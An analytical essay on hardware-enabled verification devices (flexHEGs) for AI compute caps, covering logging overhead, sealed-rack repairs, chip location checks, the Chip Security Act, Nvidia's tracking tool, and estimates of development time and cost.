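Suppose a guarantee processor pauses its accelerator for a tenth of a second in one step out of 10,000 to finish a check. A single GPU would lose 0.001% of its speed. If 16,000 accelerators paused at random, about 80% of steps would contain at least one pause and the whole run would be 8% slower, which a test on one server would never reveal. Petrie and Aarne's rough limit for the slowdown is 5%, even where regulation requires the device. The guarantee processors could avoid most of the loss by pausing all the accelerators in the same step, as long as the owner still couldn't predict which operations they would check.

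Interruptions also complicate the count of operations. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint reloaded from storage counts as outside data, so the waiting rule described earlier might delay its use by three months. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would have to save a signed copy of their log with every checkpoint and verify both when the job resumes.

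The operator then has to decide what to do with the counters. If the accelerators keep their old sessions, the count includes work done after the last checkpoint, even though the fault erased it. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had erased 15 minutes of work, the loss would have been about 116 hours, or 9% of the 54-day run, which would matter to a developer close to a cap.

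Restarting every accelerator with a new session leaves the lost work out of the count, but adds 16,000 entries to the log each time. After 466 restarts, the log would have grown from less than half a megabyte to 209 megabytes, with about 7.5 million entries. The guarantee processors could shorten the log by replacing all the finished sessions in a checkpoint with one signed total, since those counts can no longer rise. This could count some work twice if a developer later combined data from two checkpoints with a shared history, but it would never undercount.

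Petrie and Aarne call for a method of combining records that tolerates hardware failures, and leave its design to future work. Without one, a system would lose track of the Llama 3 run within the first few hours.

### Attacking the whole system

Testers have to attack the assembled system even if each part has survived attacks on its own, because the connections between the parts are new. For example, an enclosure may protect the guarantee processor perfectly, but the processor's readings of the accelerator's memory may pass through a component that the owner can reprogram.

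Petrie and Aarne ask how hard it would be to falsify a whole compute graph if an attacker could fake these memory readings but not the network traffic. They want a design in which falsification gets harder with every operation. For example, an attacker disguising a training step would have to invent memory contents that match the data other accelerators receive, and keep them consistent for millions of steps. In a bad design, one patch to the memory readings would falsify the entire run. Nobody knows yet which kind of design a network-card interlock would be.

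They also recommend testing how easily developers can use the system, and drafting standards that outsiders can use to judge systems they did not build. A treaty would need such standards because each side would probably bring its own hardware.

Common interfaces would reduce the work of adapting the system to new accelerators. The NVL72 uses the open MGX rack standard, so an enclosure built to those dimensions could also fit other MGX equipment. Compute graphs need an agreed format too. Petrie and Aarne list several existing formats that could be a starting point, including StableHLO and ONNX, which describe a model's operations without tying them to one chip. A checker that reads a common format could handle logs from both American and Chinese accelerators, although somebody would still have to translate each manufacturer's kernels into that format.

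### How often a sealed rack would need repairs

Whether an operator could accept a permanently sealed enclosure depends on how often the hardware fails. Petrie and Aarne list maintenance frequency among the open questions that most need investigation.

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate. Applying the 78% hardware share of the unexpected interruptions to all 466, including the planned ones, gives a figure on the high side:

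466 × 0.78 ≈ 363 hardware faults in 54 days

363 ÷ 16,000 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.15 faults per accelerator per year

0.15 × 72 ≈ 11 faults per 72-accelerator rack per year

A sealed rack would therefore have a fault about every 33 days, and a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have nearly seven a day. The estimate leaves out faults that did not stop the job, so it isn't a strict upper limit on all faults.

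Operators can deal with many faults without opening the rack. Restarting the accelerator clears some errors. Other faults occur in parts that a designer can put outside the barrier, such as power supplies and the cables between racks. If an accelerator fails permanently, the operator can leave it in place and use the others.

The last option requires spare capacity. Solid-state drives, for example, contain more memory than their stated capacity and stop using the parts that wear out. The table applies the same idea to a rack of 72 accelerators that stays sealed for three years. It assumes that faults are independent, occur at a steady rate and affect one accelerator each. The spares are enough for 95% of racks to keep their full working capacity throughout.

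| Faults that permanently disable an accelerator | Lost after 1 year | Lost after 3 years | Spares needed | Extra accelerators to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 27 | 33 | 85% |
| One in four | 3 | 8 | 12 | 20% |
| One in ten | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9% |

If every fault were permanent, sealing the rack would be far too expensive. If one in ten were permanent, sealing it would require 9% more accelerators, which is still above the 5% limit for a device that regulation requires. The true cost would be somewhat lower, because operators already keep spare machines and could use the extra accelerators for small jobs until they were needed.

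Spares also work better in some networks than in others. The central switches in an NVL72 let the other accelerators keep working when one fails. Google's TPUs are arranged in a grid and pass data through their neighbours, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single failure causes real routing problems. Spare accelerators don't help when a shared part fails. For example, a leaking coolant pipe could shut down a whole rack.

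A builder could improve these numbers by running each rack at full load for some weeks before sealing it, to expose parts that were faulty from the start. Sealing each tray separately would also help, because a technician could replace a tray containing a dead accelerator with another sealed tray without opening either. Three working accelerators would come out with the broken one, but a supervised workshop could recover them. However, sealing trays separately would mean that NVLink traffic leaves the enclosure and needs encryption.

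Repairs inside the enclosure need rules that keep technicians from using maintenance as a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest structured access but do not work out a procedure. One possibility is for the guarantee processor to close its log and erase its keys before anyone opens the enclosure. Representatives of both sides would watch the repair and keep track of the removed part, because an attacker could practise on it. Inspectors would then check the seals and issue new keys. If one fault in ten required this, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would need about five openings a week, which on-site inspectors could manage. If every fault did, there would be about seven a day, and the inspectors would spend most of their time on repairs.

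Meta's run used H100s, which are two generations older than the accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack. Newer racks hold more hardware in less space and depend on liquid cooling, so their failure rate could be quite different. The companies that operate them can best measure it. The most useful figure for an enclosure designer would be the number of repairs that require access to the accelerator, which a count of interrupted jobs doesn't give.

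### Location checks, the nearest precedent

Checks on where chips are have gone from proposal to commercial use while flexHEGs have remained in the laboratory. The strongest remote method works by timing. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with its own key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is

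distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment on the route can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if somebody has copied its key.

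In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed such checks as a way to enforce export controls. Its *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that they are possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they have serious shortcomings that CSET thinks policymakers have neglected.

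Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, explained the comparison to Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET assessed five kinds of method, and only timed messages and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them. Inspections would still be useful for following up a suspicious result.

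CSET also recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers. Using a third party would avoid the conflict of interest a manufacturer has when it checks its own customers.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres and could also indicate which country the chips were in. Tom's Hardware's undated *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an intermediate step, in which cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The general requirement for newer cloud providers outside the United States followed on 30 November 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity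 and location of Nvidia products so that the Commerce Department can audit them.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date, and cited a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported that Nvidia would also send inspectors. The article's headline refers to "hardware-level location tracking", but other accounts describe Fleet Intelligence as software, which is more plausible for a free tool that already covers more than 100,000 installed GPUs.

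That coverage is modest compared with the scale of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers have no reason to install Nvidia's software, so the tool is more likely to detect smuggling when a provider has declared its chips and some of them later disappear.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check through the Chip Security Act, which members introduced in May 2025. By July 2026 there was a move to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement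 was needed and said that negotiators might release the text within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so as of early December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original deadlines with those in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The dates in the last column assume that the act becomes law in December 2026 and that negotiators keep the March deadlines.

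| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism that can reveal diversion | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A federal rule requires reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| The Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| The department may require those mechanisms | – | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

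The definition of a security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits at the customer's site. An exporter might therefore comply without changing a chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The same weakness would undermine the inspections that a tamper-evident flexHEG depends on.

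The reporting rule also has to deal with broken hardware. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled or may have failed. At Meta's rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 42 hardware faults a day. The March text allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report it, and a flexHEG's "all OK" signal would need a similar allowance. If the allowance is too long, an attacker will have time to tamper with a chip that is supposedly under repair.

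The assessment of stronger mechanisms is probably the part most relevant to flexHEGs, because it could lead to requirements for new hardware. But the department would not have to impose them, and the act applies only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, whereas a training cap under a treaty would also have to cover data centres in the United States.

### Why a location check is easier

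| | Location check | FlexHEG cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This chip is near its declared site | This model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train |
| Evidence | A signed reply and its delay | Linked logs from every accelerator in the run |
| Frequency | Occasional | Continuous, for months |
| Effect on the workload | Almost none | Possible delay at every data transfer |
| New hardware | None for many current chips | A guarantee processor and an enclosure |
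| Result of a false alarm | Somebody investigates | A job may stop, or a certificate may be refused |

The location check also tolerates much larger errors. An uncertainty of 20 miles hardly matters when the question is whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen. The check can miss some diverted chips and still provide useful leads, whereas a training cap fails if a developer can reliably hide part of one large run.

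A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it or for what. A chip can stay at its declared address in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that data centres in other countries could otherwise be a way around the controls. Enforcing a rule about who uses the chips, or for what, would require some of the customer and workload information that a location check avoids collecting.

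### What chipmakers have agreed to do

Even this easier check led to a dispute over feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

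Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and said that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Both statements could also be honest. The association represents many companies, some of which may lack the necessary features, and a check that satisfies an auditor is easier to build than one that defeats a determined smuggler. But 18 days after the article appeared, Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for a class of customers. That makes it hard to argue that basic tracking of Nvidia's chips is infeasible, although it is still unclear whether the tracking would withstand a serious attack.

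The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than any technical advance. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang acknowledged there that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. By then, Fleet Intelligence had existed for almost a year. A flexHEG developer can take some encouragement from how quickly a manufacturer can make an optional tool a condition of doing business, but this tool was ready, belonged to the manufacturer and was free to customers.

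Nvidia has been much less willing to give anyone the power to stop its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that these would give hackers a way in. A flexHEG with a public design would not be a secret backdoor, but it could still be open to hackers. It could avoid conflict with Nvidia's position only if it verified compliance with rules without enforcing them.

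Foster plans to introduce another bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. If the chip itself has to enforce the licence, Nvidia would have to build the kind of control it said in 2025 its chips should not have.

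## Estimating the years and the cost

Engineers outside the chip industry could develop a flexHEG even if Nvidia refused to help. Petrie and Aarne planned such a project in April 2025, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. It would produce a verification tool compatible with leading accelerators, consisting of a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock on the network card and automatic checks of a compute graph. An enclosure that could enforce rules on an openly hostile state might become a separate project. They suggest that governments with access to classified research could best judge whether it is feasible.

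### Four projects

The table shows how much work each project would need.

| Project | Result | Depends on | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enclosure | A tamper-evident design that data centres could retrofit within 1–3 years | – | 2–10 |
| 2. Guarantee processor | A study of existing network cards, and an open design for a new processor | Project 1, for physical security | 2–4 for the study, 10–40 for the design |
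| 3. Compute graph | A language for describing workloads, checks on each operation, and tools that translate kernels into the language | Project 2 | About 24 |
| 4. Automatic checks | Software that decides whether the combined logs satisfy a rule | Projects 2 and 3 | 4 for basic checks, 10 or more for advanced ones |

The low figures add up to 42 person-years with only basic checks, such as counting linked accelerators or FLOP. The high figures add up to 92 person-years with advanced checks, such as recognising reinforcement learning or confirming that a developer ran safety tests properly. The total could be higher because the estimate for advanced checks has no upper limit.

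At the $200,000 per person-year assumed earlier, labour would cost $8.4 million to $18.4 million. At $400,000, which may be more realistic for experienced chip designers, it would cost $16.8 million to $36.8 million. The $4.1 million announced in the 2024 grant round would pay for 10 to 20 person-years at these rates, so it could not have funded the smallest version of the plan.

The rest of the $100 million could easily be spent on hardware. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes costs tens of millions. The estimate of 42 to 92 person-years also excludes the work of combining the four results, and the plan requires manufacturing a processor as well as designing it. Making a small batch of advanced chips is expensive, though a team could postpone that cost by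 using an FPGA.

The dependencies apply mainly to the finished system, so much of the development can happen in parallel. While some engineers write the graph-logging software, others can test automatic checks on graphs from PyTorch. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting all four projects at a modest size, then adding people wherever progress is too slow or more effort would help most.

A team of 20 would need at least 2.1 years to do 42 person-years of work, and at least 4.6 years to do 92. The project would take longer because the last tests need all the parts, and slow hiring could delay it further. IFP reports that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. A team of 20 would equal two-fifths of that number, although the project could recruit chip designers, firmware engineers and mathematicians who have never worked on AI policy.

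The estimate of 24 person-years for the compute graph is probably the least reliable. It comes from the report that assumed an accelerator runs ten kernels a second, and Chen later measured about 19,000. Software that can handle the higher rate may need a different design. If the compute graph proves too difficult, Petrie and Aarne would keep the enclosure and processor and classify workloads from signs such as power use. That would save most of Project 3, but the guarantees would be less exact.

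### When each clock starts

Petrie and Aarne give separate estimates for adding parts to existing accelerators and for building them into new ones. The dates below are based on work starting in January 2027.

| Route | What starts the clock | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | A large, funded project begins | 2–4 years | January 2029 to January 2031 |
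| Built into new accelerators | The chipmaker begins active work | 3.7–7.9 years | September 2030 to November 2034 |
| Built in after an outside team has proved the design | The outside project begins | 5.7–11.9 years | September 2032 to November 2038 |

The second estimate starts with the 1 to 4 years it might take to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs. That range is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, but some sources say a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to release. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development.

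The estimate for this route starts when a chipmaker assigns engineers to the work, not when a government announces a policy or a donor pays for a prototype. No chipmaker has publicly said that it has assigned engineers. The last row adds the first two estimates together, which assumes that chipmakers wait for an outside team to finish. The total would be too long if a chipmaker began preparing while the outside project was still under way.

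The starting point for the retrofit estimate of two to four years is less clear. The table counts from the start of the project because the plan's estimate for a usable enclosure is one to three years. If the retrofit period began only after all four projects were complete, every date in the first row would be later.

The retrofit estimate also runs only until deployment becomes possible, while the built-in estimate runs until older chips no longer matter at the frontier. The retrofit estimate therefore leaves out the time needed to install the devices. Equipping a million accelerators in a year would mean fitting, sealing and inspecting about 38 racks of 72 accelerators every day.

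### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Old chips become less important mainly because companies buy so many new ones. Suppose that every new chip has a flexHEG, the old chips keep running, and the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year. The time until old chips provide only a share s of the total is

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

| Annual growth | Years until old chips provide 10% |
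|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 2.3 times | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 3.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 |

Growth of 2.3 times a year means doubling every ten months, the rate in the Epoch AI research that Petrie and Aarne used. Growth was faster in 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If that rate continued, the wait would be about eight months shorter.

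A chip shortage may delay the replacement of existing AI chips, because companies would receive fewer new chips and have more reason to keep their old ones. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

Sales can switch to a new generation of chips much faster than data centres do. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived in late 2024 and made up most of its sales by mid-2025. But the previous generation stayed on sale through late 2025, and its sales rose after the changeover was supposedly almost complete. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but customers could still use the H100s they had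 already bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so its chips stay in service for several years.

Replacing most of the old chips may also not be enough, because a small share of a very large stock can still provide a lot of computing power. The stock in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, enough for over 900 clusters that could each reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. These chips may be useless for competing with the best models of 2034, but a treaty with a fixed cap would still have to account for them. Governments could register and inspect the old chips, retrofit them or pay owners to retire them. Otherwise the cap would remain easy to evade long after flexHEGs had become standard on new hardware.

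### Other estimates

Other groups' development times are similar, although they don't all describe the same device.

| Source | What it covers | Development | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into accelerators | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 more years |
| CNAS | Stronger security in leading AI chips | 1.5–4 years | 4 more years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | One flexHEG design for existing chips | Under 2 years, including tests | No figure |
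| Longview Philanthropy | Working flexHEGs from one research organisation | 2–3 years | No figure |

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of serious technical work, mostly to make the hardware resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same research for a further four years of deployment. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

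The CNAS estimate is also almost three years old. If chip firms had begun when CNAS published it, the fastest could have finished the technical work by mid-2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed flexHEGs at TRL 2–3 in April 2026. That rating is based on published evidence, and on the more cautious assessment where sources disagree, so it could miss private work. Even so, the estimate's age alone doesn't justify subtracting three years from it.

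In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the unsolved problems but do not predict a date. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They group flexHEGs with devices that intercept data between chips. Such devices could be retrofitted, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the accelerator. The remaining work includes designing the devices, proving from network data that a cluster ran only its declared job, and building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The four-project plan has no budget for these clusters.

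Baker and colleagues also include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, so governments could start verifying an agreement before flexHEGs were ready, though with less certainty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics when it assesses possible agreements. Pessimism is sensible for schedules too, because most of the short estimates above assume money, access to hardware and cooperation from companies, and no flexHEG project has yet had all three.

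### Whether AI could shorten the work

AI is most likely to help with the software. IFP reports that the length of programming tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Projects 3 and 4 are mainly software and mathematics, and account for 28 of the 42 person-years in the low estimate and 38 of the 92 in the high one. If AI halved the labour on those two projects, the totals would fall to 28 and 73 person-years. The halving is an illustrative assumption, as nobody appears to have measured AI's effect on flexHEG development.

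Proving that a processor is secure remains difficult. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) discusses formal descriptions of what a chip may reveal through side effects such as timing. It concludes that current verification methods don't scale to complex commercial processors. A guarantee processor can be simpler, but every feature that speeds it up gives engineers more to verify.

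Testing a chip before manufacture has become faster for reasons that have little to do with AI. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reported that the two companies used FPGAs to imitate an unfinished chip and ran tens of trillions of clock cycles within days. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would complete ten trillion cycles in about 98 minutes. This is enough to run real software and find many mistakes, but far too short to reveal a fault that appears after weeks of training.

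Faster design would also have a limited effect on the total. If chipmakers halved the 1 to 4 years of design work, the estimate for built-in hardware would fall from 3.7–7.9 years to 3.2–5.9. Most of the remaining time would be the wait for new chips to replace old ones. AI can do little to shorten a two-month test of an enclosure in a hot server, and attackers can also use AI tools to look for weaknesses.

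### What one rack could bear

Development is a small part of the cost if enough data centres use the result. A $100 million project would add $6,250 to the cost of each accelerator in a single cluster of 16,000, but only $100 per device if owners installed a million. At that scale, the cost of making and operating each device matters more.

Petrie and Aarne's rough limits, mentioned earlier (1–2% normally, 5% under regulation and 20% with support at the highest level), are estimates of what owners might accept, not of what a flexHEG would cost. Nobody appears to have published a measured cost for a complete flexHEG.

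The price of a current rack puts the percentages in dollar terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin NVL72. Other figures range from the $5 million to $7 million quoted by an industry source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* to the investment bank Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million, reported in Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

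| Price of the rack | 1–2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000–$100,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| $7.8 million | $78,000–$156,000 | $390,000 | $1.56 million |
| $9.1 million | $91,000–$182,000 | $455,000 | $1.82 million |

At the middle price, the allowance for each of the 72 GPUs is about $1,100 to $2,200 in ordinary circumstances, $5,400 under regulation and $21,700 with high-level support. The total would be slightly higher if the percentages applied to the whole data centre, including buildings and power supply.

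An allowance of $390,000 a rack has to cover lost computing power as well as network cards, sensors and metal. The parts for MIRI's proposed enclosure around eight racks would cost less than $19,000 a rack. Nvidia's existing confidential-computing features slowed one server by an average of 3% with long prompts and 5% with shorter ones. On a $7.8 million rack, a 3% loss would waste $234,000 worth of hardware, leaving $156,000, or about $2,200 per GPU, for everything else. A 5% loss would use up the whole allowance.

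Repairs could cost more than either. Even in the best case estimated earlier, a rack sealed for three years would need 9% more accelerators. At the same price, these would cost about $700,000 a rack, well above the limit for a device required by regulation. An enclosure that inspectors can open and reseal may therefore be much cheaper, even if it needs more expensive locks and sensors. The same allowance would also have to cover inspectors' wages and the cost of false alarms.

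Published cost estimates are mostly for narrower designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calculates that 10,000 of the small security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would take up less than 1% of an H100. This estimate covers the silicon but not the design work or the licensing system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes it as plausible that extra features would add only a small percentage to the price of an already expensive chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* was more cautious, leaving open whether engineers could make the system secure enough without reducing the accelerator's performance for its price too much.

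Rising chip prices make the percentages easier to meet. By Morgan Stanley's figures, the previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, cost about $4 million, so a 5% allowance has grown from $200,000 to $390,000 in one generation. Memory now accounts for about a quarter of the new rack's cost. More expensive memory doesn't raise the cost of an enclosure, but the cost of lost performance and spare accelerators does rise with the price of the rack.

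At the 5% limit, equipping 16,000 Rubin GPUs would cost about $87 million. Equipping the first large cluster could therefore cost nearly as much as the most expensive version of the development plan, and a government that funded only the research would need someone else to pay for the installation.

### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They expected companies to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and thought developers might still be using the same hardware and buildings well after 2030. Installing flexHEGs after the data centres were built would cost more.

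The target was ambitious even when it was set. A two-year retrofit project that began in April 2025 would have finished in April 2027, while a four-year project would finish in 2029. The two-year schedule required a large team, early access to hardware and easy integration. When the target was set, donors had earmarked roughly $5 million, half the low end of the proposed budget.

By December 2026 the target was almost certainly out of reach for a complete flexHEG, since nobody had publicly shown even a combined prototype. Companies will fill many of their 2027 data centres with hardware that has already been designed, such as the Vera Rubin racks now in production. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists ConnectX-9 network cards, one generation after the ConnectX-8 that Petrie and Aarne described. By the time an outside team adapts its interlock to one card, customers may already be buying the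 next one.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build what would be needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026), which suggests that they too regard the tools as unfinished. A month later IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes. It expected a complete prototype to take a series of pilots, and proposed a consortium of government and industry to provide test hardware, run competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre.

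Some of those pilots have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system the company is building on a rack of H200s. The system copies network traffic and repeats some of the work to check it. The start-up Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers with a government-funded team of attackers, who control the test plan and publish both failures and successes. These tests are closer to real conditions than most earlier experiments. Neither pilot is described as a sealed flexHEG, but both could provide the data on integration and attacks that the estimates lack.

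Partial systems, such as signed logs or firmware licensing, could still arrive in 2027. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* prioritized firmware updates and retrofits, and sought designs that owners could use within one to five years. Petrie and colleagues warned that early versions might support only simple rules, though these could be useful to a national regulator.

Deployment would still be useful after the target date. If computing power kept growing 2.3 times a year and every new accelerator had a flexHEG from January 2029, chips with flexHEGs would provide four-fifths of the world's AI computing power by January 2031. But a longer delay would leave more older chips that inspectors would have to track in other ways.

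According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, at least a year before a retrofit that starts in January 2027 is likely to be ready. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement by 2028 would probably have to depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.
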